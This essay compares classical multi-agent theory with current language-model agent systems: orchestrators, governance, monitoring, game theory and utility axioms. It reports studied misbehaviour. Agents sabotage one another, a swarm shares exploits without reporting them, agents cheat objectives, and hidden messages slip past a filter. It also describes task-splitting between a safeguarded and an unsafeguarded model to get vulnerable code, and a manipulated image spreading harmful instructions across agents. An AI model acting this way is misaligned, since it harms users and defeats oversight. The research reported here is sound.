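The most direct recent defence of the classical approach is a position paper that La Malfa and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They argue that many language-model systems described as multi-agent lack the features that gave the term its meaning, such as autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. They worry partly that developers who ignore the older literature will waste time on problems it has already addressed.

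They support this with surveys of published work, the largest of which covers 112 benchmark and evaluation papers from 2023 to April 2025. In most of these papers, the agents see only part of an environment that changes in discrete steps and responds deterministically, and the great majority present the environment as text. La Malfa and colleagues see two problems. First, a text environment suits language models and excludes other kinds of agent, whereas classical researchers tried to describe environments while assuming little about the agents that would enter them. Second, a deterministic environment offers little assurance when the agents themselves are not deterministic. Many language models give varying answers even at settings meant to prevent this, so nobody can guarantee that a model will carry out a safety procedure whenever a certain event occurs. This also weakens the 1996 argument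 that programs suit game theory because they are predictable.

Most of the systems also run their agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel batches, while agents in the classical sense act whenever they are ready. Such an agent can receive new data before it has finished processing earlier data, but researchers have known since the 1990s how to store the new data or tell the sender to wait. La Malfa and colleagues list 22 works that use or study asynchronous interaction (five frameworks and 17 applications). They want asynchronous interaction to be the default and turn-taking the exception.

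La Malfa and colleagues also examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that its parts do not show on their own. Only a few define a clear measure of it. In most, the researchers run the system and then describe whatever looked interesting. La Malfa and colleagues suggest starting from the agents' objective functions. If agents have to maximise productivity and one of them finds a way to cheat the measure, the stated objective explains what happened. If the agents begin to pursue an objective that nobody gave them, that is a different and stronger kind of emergence. This is a further reason to write down a utility function, even for agents that may not follow it, because without a stated objective an observer has no baseline for calling a behaviour unexpected.

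The counts describe research habits and don't show that systems built on classical lines work better. The 112 papers come from one curated online list and are benchmarks, not products in use. The figure of 22 has no total, so we can't calculate what share of systems are asynchronous. All the surveys also predate the past year and a half of agent development. La Malfa and colleagues rely on other people's results for evidence about performance. Cemri and colleagues, for instance, attributed 37% of the failures they studied to misalignment between agents or poor coordination. In the Camel framework, pairs of models sometimes swapped roles by mistake or got stuck exchanging messages endlessly.

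La Malfa and colleagues defend only some of the classical assumptions. They want well-defined environments, quantifiable objectives and formal verification, which brings them close to Rosenschein and Zlotkin in method. But they criticize central coordinators, which they see as a substitute for joint training. An orchestrator that monitors other agents may also lose track of which agent did what or had which goal, since language models tend to merge everything they have read and are poor at separating what different agents know. They want agents that can understand one another's goals, negotiate and ask for help, and they would train models to cooperate and compete from the start because they doubt that later fine-tuning is enough. One opposing view they present is that an orchestrator and a predefined workflow are sufficient, which is how Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had designed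 their agent tools.

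## The case for one designer and a central coordinator

Developers who rely on an orchestrator can reply to La Malfa and colleagues that the classical assumptions cause trouble only for people who can't make them true. A company that builds and runs every agent in a system can make them true, because it decides what counts as a good result, writes all the instructions, puts one agent in charge if it wants to, and chooses what the agents may access. On this view, such a company has no reason to give up assumptions that make its system easier to build, test and correct just because they would fail elsewhere.

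Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a case of this kind. The system answers research questions by sending several agents to search the web at once. To judge the answers, the engineers wrote a rubric that covers accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and sensible use of tools, and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 1. The score comes close to a utility function for the whole team, and the engineers didn't have to elicit it from an outside party. The first test set had about 20 queries modelled on real use. The engineers found this enough at first, because a single change to a prompt could move the success rate from 30% to 80%. The rubric records what the company wants, which may differ from what the agents pursue.

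A single designer can still do without a coordinator, as in the Contract Net.

### The Contract Net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) aims to let a network of processors share work without a central controller or common memory. A node with a task to hand out is the manager for that task, and the node that carries it out is the contractor. Any node can take either role, and nodes often hold both at once for different tasks. In Smith's example, a network maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some nodes have processing power but no sensors, so they look for sensor nodes to supply signal data.

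1. **Announcement.** Node 25 broadcasts a message with a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (a sensor, and a position in area A), the information that a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible sensor node ranks the announcements it has received by distance. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends that manager a bid. Node 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
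3. **Award.** The manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Node 42 receives a contract for two of its three.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends back interim or final results. It may also split the task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager in turn. A manager can cancel a contract at any time, and the cancellation ends every subcontract beneath it.

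Sensor nodes look for the nearest manager, while managers look for good coverage. Smith decided against ranking tasks by a single priority number, which would assume that all nodes agree on what is important and that importance fits on one scale. So agents can have a common designer without sharing a utility function.

The protocol does need honest bids, because node 25 cannot check which sensors node 42 has and a false bid carries no penalty. It also needs honest replies when nobody bids. The manager can then ask the nodes whether they are busy, ineligible or ranked the task low, and it will wait, loosen the conditions or do the job itself depending on the replies. A node from another firm could avoid all work by answering "busy" every time. Smith's nodes had no reason to lie, because one designer specified how they bid and they had no interests of their own. For the same reason, paying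 them would have achieved nothing. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, a 1981 paper by Davis and Smith, describes such systems as "perfectly willing to accommodate one another".

Willing agents can still divide the work badly. Davis and Smith give an example in which managers A and B each have one task, and contractors X and Y have both bid for both. The managers rate the bids from 0 to 1:

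| | Contractor X | Contractor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A's rating | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Manager B's rating | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers choose X. Bids are binding in Smith's implementation, so X puts the two tasks in a queue while Y stands idle. If X could turn B down, B would have to make do with Y, and the ratings would add up to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If A had settled for Y, they would have added up to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. (Adding them assumes that both managers rate on the same scale, which a common designer can arrange.)

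This only slightly resembles the prisoner's dilemma, to which Davis and Smith compared it. A gains nothing from B's loss, and a manager programmed to help the whole network would give up 0.1 so that B could gain 0.6, if it could see B's ratings. The managers lack information, which no payment or penalty would supply. They could exchange ratings before every award, but that would add messages and delay. Davis and Smith accepted some poor matches instead, and in a small set of experiments they found that these did no serious harm to overall performance. Some poor matches also come from timing, as when a better task turns up just after a node has bid. A coordinator that saw both rows of the table would have avoided the clash over X, but it could not have foreseen the late task.

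### Lead agents and workers

Anthropic's research system, the modern counterpart, has such a coordinator. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off text once the lead's working context passes 200,000 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each searches one part of the subject and returns a summary of its findings. The lead merges these summaries, decides whether more searches are needed and writes the report. Another agent then adds the citations.

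This arrangement has no bidding, because the lead creates workers for the task and doesn't have to find out which existing nodes are idle and suitable. The hard part becomes describing the task. At first the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers then instructed the lead to give every worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Smith's announcements had slots for some of the same information. The engineers also added rules about team size to the prompts, since early versions had launched 50 subagents to answer simple questions. The rules assign one agent to finding a simple fact, two to four to a comparison, and more than ten only to complex research.

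Developers have mostly recommended keeping the structure simple. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from the software company Cognition, argues from the principles that agents should share context and that actions carry implicit decisions. Suppose two agents each write half of a billing program, and one treats a missing price as zero while the other treats it as an error. Neither mentions its choice, because neither has registered it as a decision, and the halves don't work together. Ten months later, Yan reported that Cognition had multi-agent systems that worked in practice, but only a narrow kind in which several agents contribute to a task and a single thread of work makes the changes. Swarms of agents that write in parallel had still not caught on.

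Anthropic's engineers gave similar advice in 2025, recommending against a team where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. They thought that most coding suited teams less well than research did. Token use is another reason to use teams sparingly. Their multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many.

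Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that hierarchies suit current models because agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking. A title alone does not create a working hierarchy, since naming one agent "CEO" made little difference to swarms that were building a computer game. Clearly defining what agents request and return may matter more than ranking them.

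In the largest published example, a team of one lead and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The researchers told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead about anything unclear. The agents also claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, so they could coordinate without sending everything through the lead. The problem suited this design unusually well. The researchers had already given the lead much of the division of labour by supplying a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof, and software checked every step.

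### Answering for the system

The safety argument for single ownership is that one organisation can act when something goes wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers of deployment. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents and can intervene anywhere in the system without asking permission. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none of them can intervene across the whole system without permission. Open environments have no central authority, and no existing body is responsible for some of the risks. A customer harmed by a system under singular governance has one organisation to complain to, and that organisation can't blame another firm's agent.

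Central control also makes it possible to monitor everything the agents do. In Martin's experiment, each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine without internet access, and all its requests went through a single gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Smith's protocol already had a way to stop work, since cancelling a contract also cancels any work the contractor has passed on to others.

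A single designer can also correct faults more easily. Users told Anthropic that its research agents were missing obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents were searching badly, choosing poor sources or hitting broken tools. They found out by recording full traces of the agents' work. The automated tests had also missed the agents' preference for content farms over academic papers, but human testers noticed it, and the engineers helped to fix it by adding advice on sources to the prompts. If the agents had belonged to three companies, each company would have held only its own part of the trace and could have changed only its own prompts.

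A known set of agents makes testing more informative, because the owner can test the same agents that will later work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the harm that a failure could do. It warns that agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe together. In one of its hypothetical cases, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent, doing its own job correctly, then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. An owner with access to the whole chain can trace the order back to the chart and add a check there, but only if they think to investigate. A new model version can also change how the agents interact, so the owner has to test again after each update.

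Common ownership does not guarantee common goals either. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2026, researchers told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some later worked out what had happened and agreed to a truce, and with one of the newer models nearly all runs ended that way. Anyone who had seen all three instructions together would have noticed the conflict before the agents started, so the result partly supports using a coordinator. It also means that the owner of language-model agents has to arrange for them to be benevolent and check that they are, whereas Smith could simply program his agents that way.

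### A single point of failure

If a coordinator fails, the whole team may stop. In 2025 Anthropic's lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay everything. It also couldn't redirect a subagent that had gone in the wrong direction. The Contract Net, by contrast, was designed so that no single node can block the bidding by failing. A manager that detects a contractor's failure can announce the task again.

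Developers can deal with stoppages through ordinary engineering. Anthropic's system saves its progress at regular checkpoints, retries failed steps and resumes from the point of failure. In Martin's experiment, the finished proofs and the task list were stored in a repository and a database outside the agents' own machines, so a replacement lead could in principle have picked them up.

Bad decisions by the lead are harder to guard against. If the lead divides a question wrongly, every worker may do its part well and the answer will still be wrong. The workers are poorly placed to notice because, as Reid and colleagues observed in 2025, they generally can't see the full task. Checkpoints don't help, because they restore the bad plan too. The system needs a check that doesn't rely on the lead's judgement. The Fermat team had proof-checking software, but there is nothing comparable for a report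 on the semiconductor market. An agent that attaches citations can find a source for a claim without discovering that the lead never asked about an important supplier.

Removing the coordinator would solve only part of the problem, because a common designer is also a single point of failure. An error in the bidding procedure that Smith's nodes shared would have affected all of them, even if the network could survive the loss of any one. Agents that run on the same language model share far more than a bidding procedure. In one of Anthropic's game-building experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a code branch the same name. That did no harm, but an owner who adds a second agent to check the first may get the same mistake twice. Using models from several companies would reduce the overlap, but the owner would then rely on agents they understand less well.

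### Keeping track of what each agent knows

Davis and Smith saw a basic conflict in any divided system. Consistent behaviour requires complete knowledge, but dividing the work leaves each part with incomplete knowledge. A coordinator faces the same conflict. La Malfa and colleagues doubt that a language model can keep track of which agent knows what. The worker agents in Anthropic's system send back summaries, which give the lead agent less to read but tell it only what each worker included.

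The developers address this by storing the state of the project outside the lead's context, so no one has to remember who is doing what. In Anthropic's first attempts at a computer-checked proof of Fermat's theorem, before the run with 1,000 agents, the agents lost track of where the project stood and stopped collaborating effectively. The team solved this by moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. Any agent could look up which pieces were unproved and ready to work on. The database served a similar purpose in the later run.

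Such a record contains only what the agents write down, but Yan worried about decisions they make without recording them. Those unrecorded decisions matter little in a formal proof, because a lemma's statement fixes exactly what other agents may rely on, however its author proved it. Two halves of a billing program rarely have such a precise boundary, which is a good reason to let only one agent make the changes.

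### Leaking boundaries

All these arguments assume that the owner knows where its system ends. Martin's agents could work without the internet because everything they needed to prove a theorem was already on their machines. A research assistant would be of little use without the web, and strangers write what it reads there. Anthropic's engineers had a mild version of this problem with outside tools, whose descriptions varied wildly in quality and could lead an agent to take entirely the wrong approach. Problems can also start inside the system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents that passed exploits to one another over a message board and used them in an attack, apparently without any agent trying to report it.

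An owner can respond by restricting what its agents may do outside, which is one of the two approaches to open environments that Reid and colleagues discuss in their 2026 framework ("lock down the operating scope"). It can also treat everything from outside as material to inspect, and keep all decisions with its own agents. This is reasonable for a web page but works less well for another firm's agent, which can bargain, tell different people different things and keep its records private. The company behind Ana's assistant can log every message the assistant sends to Ben's, limit which appointments it may move and switch it off, but the company can't find out whether Ben is really busy at 11:00 or correct Ben's assistant if it lies.

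Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects this situation to become common, with a few platforms governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between them. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to establish which tier a system belongs to before they deploy it. That tier may soon change, even if the system's owner changes nothing. For example, if a hotel replaces its booking form with an agent, a travel assistant that used to fill in the form is now negotiating with an unfamiliar agent.

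## The case for relaxing the assumptions in open deployment

A travel assistant negotiating with a hotel's agent has no information about who trained that agent, how it learns or what its owner has told it to achieve. In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article by Shoham, Powers and Grenager together with replies from other researchers, who disagreed about how much of multi-agent learning could be covered by game theory.

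### The exchange of 2007

Shoham and colleagues discussed only known, fully observable games, and they acknowledged that most of the results they surveyed concerned two agents in self-play, meaning that both agents use the learning procedure under study. They asked whether researchers had chosen this case for technical convenience or because they thought other cases were less relevant.

Q-learning is a standard method for single agents. The agent keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each state and corrects it after every reward. Some researchers applied the method to groups by having each agent treat the others as part of the environment. This is defensible if the others choose their actions with fixed probabilities, but it can fail once they adapt. For example, it could fail for a travel assistant if a hotel's agent raises its prices after seeing what travel assistants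 accept.

Another warning came from their example of what they call a Stackelberg game, in which a row player teaches a column player. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player repeatedly chooses Up in the hope of moving play from Down and Left to Up and Right. It can be confident that this will work only if it knows the column player's payoffs. Suppose the column player's payoffs in the top row were reversed, with 2 for Left and 0 for Right. The column player would then answer Up with Left, and the row player would earn 1 a round instead of 2 for as long as it kept choosing Up. A travel assistant takes the same risk when it turns down a high price in the hope that the hotel's agent will learn to offer a lower one, because it can't see what the hotel gains by holding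 out.

Teaching also requires a partner who will come back. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, consider a large population of agents that meet at random and see only their own encounters. An agent is unlikely to meet the same partner again soon, or anyone who has dealt with that partner, so short-sighted play is close to optimal unless the agent is extremely patient. In this respect openness makes the agent's decision easier, unless the hotels' agents pool their records of how each assistant behaves.

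Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the article described the field too narrowly. In principle one can write any encounter between agents as a game, but Stone argued that doing so sometimes does not help find a solution. In simulated robot soccer, Stone's example, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents, sees only part of what is going on, and must decide ten times a second where to run or kick. Game theory can handle each of these features separately, but together they made the game so large that Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium with the methods of the time. Stone's own players learned only selected skills, such as how and where to pass against particular opponents, without explicitly modeling what the opponents would do.

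This objection is about scale, so better methods could weaken it, as they already had in poker. Stone also conceded that single-agent methods might be useful as a first attempt, even where their assumptions fail.

### Premises and conclusion

A soccer match at least has fixed teams, a rulebook and an agreed score. In open deployment, nobody may be able to write the game down in the first place. One can set out the resulting argument as five premises and a conclusion:

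1. Many parties build the agents, and none of them can set the goals or strategies of all the rest.
2. The agents' goals are largely implicit, and they change when an owner or user changes the instructions.
3. Nobody coordinates all the agents while they run.
4. Nobody can list in advance every situation, action and participant that the agents will meet.
5. Some of the field's guarantees require at least one of these conditions to be false.

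Therefore, those guarantees do not apply to agents in open deployment.

The argument is valid, but how much it proves depends on which guarantees the fifth premise covers. It covers only some of the results from earlier sections.

| Result | Main requirement | Against unfamiliar agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two learners reach equilibrium in self-play | Both use the same learning procedure | Lapses |
| Contract Net nodes bid honestly | One designer programs every node | Lapses |
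| Two postmen divide the savings equally | Each can work out the other's utility | Lapses unless utilities are public |
| Bidding one's true cost is best in a second-price auction | The bidder cares only about its own profit, and somebody enforces the rules | Holds if rivals do not collude with the bidder |
| An equilibrium strategy secures a minimum payoff in a two-player zero-sum game | The payoffs are known and strictly opposed | Holds |

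The last two results still hold because they do not depend on what the other agents are like. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that this is why designers can build excellent players of two-player zero-sum games without studying their opponents. When agents' interests coincide or partly overlap, there may be many good but incompatible solutions, so an agent's success depends on which one the others have adopted.

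The fourth premise also proves less than it might seem to, because a theorem can cover cases that nobody has listed. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's result on all-or-nothing deals holds for every concave domain, including ones that nobody had thought of in 1996. To apply it to a new domain, one has to check that the domain is concave, which may be hard but doesn't require listing every case that could arise.

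The second premise fits how engineers now describe agents. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines an agent by its underlying model, private memory and role. This definition has no counterpart to the reward function Rᵢ in the stochastic game, and a single evaluator scores each run of the whole system. An agent might still behave as though it were maximising something, and researchers have tried to test this by measuring models' preferences.

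### From a lapsed guarantee to a bad outcome

When a theorem's conditions fail, its conclusion is no longer guaranteed, but the outcome may still be good. Ana's and Ben's assistants are not guaranteed to settle on 14:00, for example, but one may suggest it and the other accept. Shoham and colleagues remarked that many algorithms satisfy formal criteria but fail in practice, while others work in practice without satisfying them. So they tested their own algorithms against the leading alternatives on a broad range of games, as well as proving theorems about them.

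Hammond and colleagues provide some evidence that agents will behave badly, from a small driving experiment. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two copies met on the road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without the fine-tuning failed in only 2 of 40.

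Each of the specialised drivers would have done well among drivers trained the same way, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. But the researchers deliberately gave them incompatible habits, so the experiment can't show how often deployed agents have such habits. It is just as important that the ordinary copies, which had no guarantee of coordinating either, did so 38 times out of 40.

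Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less optimistic about agents whose goals conflict, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its owner's interests at other people's expense.

### Whether older findings apply to language models

Multi-agent reinforcement learning had produced a large body of work on such conflicts before language-model agents became common. In 2024, researchers in AI safety could still argue that nobody knew how much of it would carry over. They had four differences in mind:

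- Reinforcement learners have explicit reward functions. A language model's objectives are implicit, and its owner can influence them only indirectly, through prompts and further training.
- Reinforcement learners in this field were small or medium-sized networks. Language models are very large, and the older methods need so much trial and error that they scale badly.
- Reinforcement learners learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards, whereas language models learn mainly by predicting text. This could lead groups of them to different equilibria.
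- Language models learn largely from material that people produced, and they show many of the same biases as people. Such material made up only a small part of what the older agents learned from.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the methods learning agents use to influence one another's incentives had not yet really been applied to language-model agents. Two papers later that year applied them.

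One of those methods is opponent shaping, which turns the teaching in the Stackelberg game into a training objective. The shaping agent earns its reward over many rounds while the other agent learns, so it benefits from steering what the other learns. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describes an earlier version for small networks that needs no access to the opponent's learning rule. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the shaping agent first rewards cooperation and punishes defection, then starts exploiting its opponent once the opponent cooperates reliably. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can also steer other learners, towards results that favoured the shaper in several competitive games and results that benefited both sides in cooperative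 ones.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models share a known weakness of small networks trained with standard reinforcement learning. Those networks often learn to defect in social dilemmas, because defection earns a higher reward against the other agent's current behavior. The language models tended to cooperate at first, but under the same kind of training they drifted toward defection and became opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models. The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the other agent's learning into account. In three two-player dilemmas, the resulting agents achieved higher joint payoffs and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. In one of the dilemmas, Trust-and-Split, agents must communicate in ordinary language to do well.

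Both a problem and a remedy have carried over, and the general doubt of 2024 now looks too strong. The older theory predicted what language models would do under conditions that included explicit payoffs and reinforcement learning. Those conditions removed two of the four differences, so the experiments are weaker evidence about an assistant that a company trained to please users and then only instructed to negotiate. Each owner also has to adopt the remedy separately, although selfish owners have a reason to do so because it resists exploitation.

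### Many owners and one model

Open systems have many designers, as Lesser expected, but their agents may be much more alike than he supposed. According to Hammond and colleagues, the best models cost so much to train that a few of them are likely to power a large share of agents. Agents with the same underlying model may share its errors, biases and security weaknesses. Different companies' models can also be alike, because they are trained on much of the same data and sometimes on one another's output.

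Suppose ten hotels use agents that each misread one request in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten misread the same request is 1 in 10²⁰. If the agents share a model and misread exactly the same requests, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, and so is every hotel's test score. A customer whom one agent misunderstands can normally try another hotel, but that doesn't help when all ten agents make the same mistake.

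An attacker can exploit this similarity. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image made one agent pass harmful instructions to the next, in networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach the entire network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubled at every step, it would reach a million in about 20 steps.

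Similarity between agents also has advantages. The ordinary driving models probably coordinated well partly because they had the same habits. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself in a one-off prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. Others reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's.

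A company that runs all its agents can decide how much variety it wants, but in an open system the mix of models depends on thousands of separate purchases. Each hotel may have good reasons to choose the most capable model, and no hotel bears all the harm that results when everyone chooses the same one.

### Failures between agents

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by what the agents want and what people want from the system. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together, like the drivers in their experiment. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Ana's and Ben's assistants would be in conflict if each held out for its own user's favourite slot until the meeting fell through, since both people would have preferred any of the three slots to no meeting.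 In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when sellers' pricing programs keep prices high together.

They add seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures:

- Agents have private information.
- Small changes can spread through networks.
- Training or competition can select for bad behaviour.
- Agents that adapt to one another can create unstable feedback.
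- Agents may be unable to make credible promises.
- A group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Interaction creates new openings for attackers.

An assistant could, for instance, book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. This would serve its user well, and the assistant might get full marks if tested alone. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked and half empty, even if every assistant understood its instructions.

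Losses can also build up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles and answer the same factual questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Hammond and colleagues also describe a test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents had to avoid overusing shared resources such as fish stocks or pasture. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. These models are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

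More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem of private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no bargaining procedure can generally guarantee that they trade whenever trade would benefit both. Each has a reason to demand a better price, even at the risk of losing the deal. The critics rely here on a classical theorem about rational agents, which suggests that they should not reject the theory along with the assumptions they dispute.

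Hammond and colleagues' classification is useful for judging proposed remedies. They doubt that an intervention will work in open settings if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or somebody to change the agents' objectives. Companies that develop agents independently have no obligation to accept either requirement. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as wider access to AI and greater robustness, so their classification can't show that an open system is worse on balance than a centrally controlled one.

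### Attackers among the agents

The dishonest postman lies to save himself a walk, and a suitable set of deals can remove his incentive to lie. But an attacker may want the other postman's letters to go missing, and will accept a loss to make that happen. Distributed problem solving excludes such attackers by assuming that agents are benevolent. Schroeder de Witt points out that federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, also assumes largely cooperative participants. AI security research does consider attackers, but it has mostly studied attacks on single models.

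Schroeder de Witt lists eleven overlapping kinds of threat and does not claim that the list is complete. Some extend familiar problems, such as leaks of private data and manipulation of the public. Others require several agents: secret collusion, swarms that overwhelm a target, attacks on the agents that supervise others, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. The list also includes harmful behaviour that emerges without any attacker.

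The clearest experimental case comes from Jones and colleagues, as described by Schroeder de Witt. They paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had disabled. An attacker can give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to the first model and the openly harmful parts to the second. The pair produced the intended vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. The stronger model's developer could have tested it thoroughly and still missed this risk, because the model did nothing that looked wrong.

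Treating every partner as a possible attacker also has a drawback. Suppose an agent gains 3 points by cooperating with an honest partner and loses 30 by cooperating with an attacker. If it can't tell them apart, it should stop cooperating once more than one partner in eleven is an attacker. Schroeder de Witt warns that such suspicion could destroy cooperation. An attacker might cause this just by convincing agents that attackers are common.

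Defences can also hinder legitimate work. An expanded version of the paper reports a test in which a team of agents wrote small programs with and without a filter that reworded their messages to remove any hidden content. The team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts without the filter, but in only 3 or 4 with it, depending on the type of rewording. Some hidden channels survived the filter.

Game theorists do model attackers, however. In a security game, a defender commits to a randomised schedule of patrols and an attacker responds to it, much as the column player responds to the row player in the Stackelberg game. Los Angeles International Airport used ARMOR, a system based on this model. The defender needs some estimate of what the attacker values, but doesn't need the attacker to cooperate or be honest.

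### The demand for a replacement

Defenders of the classical approach can reply that every theory idealises. The postmen problem, for example, leaves out the weather, and nobody considers that a flaw. On this view, critics who show that an assumption is false must also offer another theory that makes better predictions.

Fudenberg and Levine came closest to this reply in the 2007 exchange, although they agreed with much of the criticism, including that researchers had adopted equilibrium too quickly. They objected to the rock-paper-scissors tournament as an example because the winner's strategy is weak evidence of whether equilibrium describes the players as a group. Each player might follow a simple fixed rule while the population was so well mixed that no other strategy would do better on average.

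They asked for a model of play outside equilibrium that researchers could estimate from data, even without knowing the players' payoffs. They also wanted plausible restrictions on the players' payoffs and strategies. Suppose a hotel's agent changes its prices every day. The agent may not have reached an equilibrium, or it may be playing an equilibrium of a more complicated game in which the hotel's costs change. Without restrictions, both explanations fit the data. The critics' second premise has the same problem, because no evidence could disprove an analyst who can attribute any change in behaviour to an implicit, shifting goal.

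Shoham and colleagues partly meet the demand. They proposed that a learning algorithm should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, perform well against copies of itself, and get close to its security level against everyone else. The security level is the payoff an agent can guarantee whatever the others do. Their algorithm provably meets these conditions in two-player repeated games when the chosen opponents use fixed strategies, and later work extended it to some opponents that react to recent play. These conditions suit an agent that will meet strangers, but the last one can guarantee very little. Ana's security level in the meeting game is 0, because Ben's assistant can always write down a different slot.

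Stone offered no general theory and thought that each complex problem needed its own approach. Akhbari's vocabulary helps researchers say which part of a system they changed, but not predict what the change will do. Schroeder de Witt lists what defenders can look for, but not how often to expect it. Hammond and colleagues do make one testable prediction, that miscoordination will decline as models improve while conflict and collusion may get worse.

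The most developed alternatives come from game theorists who relaxed their own assumptions. In the computational equilibrium of Halpern and Pass, which Schroeder de Witt discusses, the effort of working out a strategy reduces an agent's utility, so a crude rule can be the best choice. Fudenberg and Levine point to self-confirming equilibrium, in which agents are right about what they regularly observe but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. A travel assistant that never haggles might go on believing that hotels won't lower their prices, because it would see nothing to correct that belief. Both concepts allow for agents that know or compute less than classical theory assumes, but an analyst using either one still has to specify what each agent gains from each outcome.

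## Do deployed agents have utility functions?

An analyst can assign utilities to an agent's outcomes only if the agent's choices are consistent enough. Economists have an exact test for this consistency, which goes back to work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. By that test, language-model agents often behave as if they had a utility function when the questions share a format, but the function tends to change with the format.

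### The axioms

The test concerns choices between lotteries, which give each outcome some probability. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M if it likes L more, and L ~ M if it is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
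- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some probability p between 0 and 1 gives pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged. L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. Suppose Ana likes 11:00 best, then 14:00, then 9:00. By continuity, some gamble between 11:00 and 9:00 is as good to her as getting 14:00 for sure. If that gamble gives 11:00 with probability 2/3, and we set u(11:00) = 4 and u(9:00) = 1, then u(14:00) must be 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 1 = 3.

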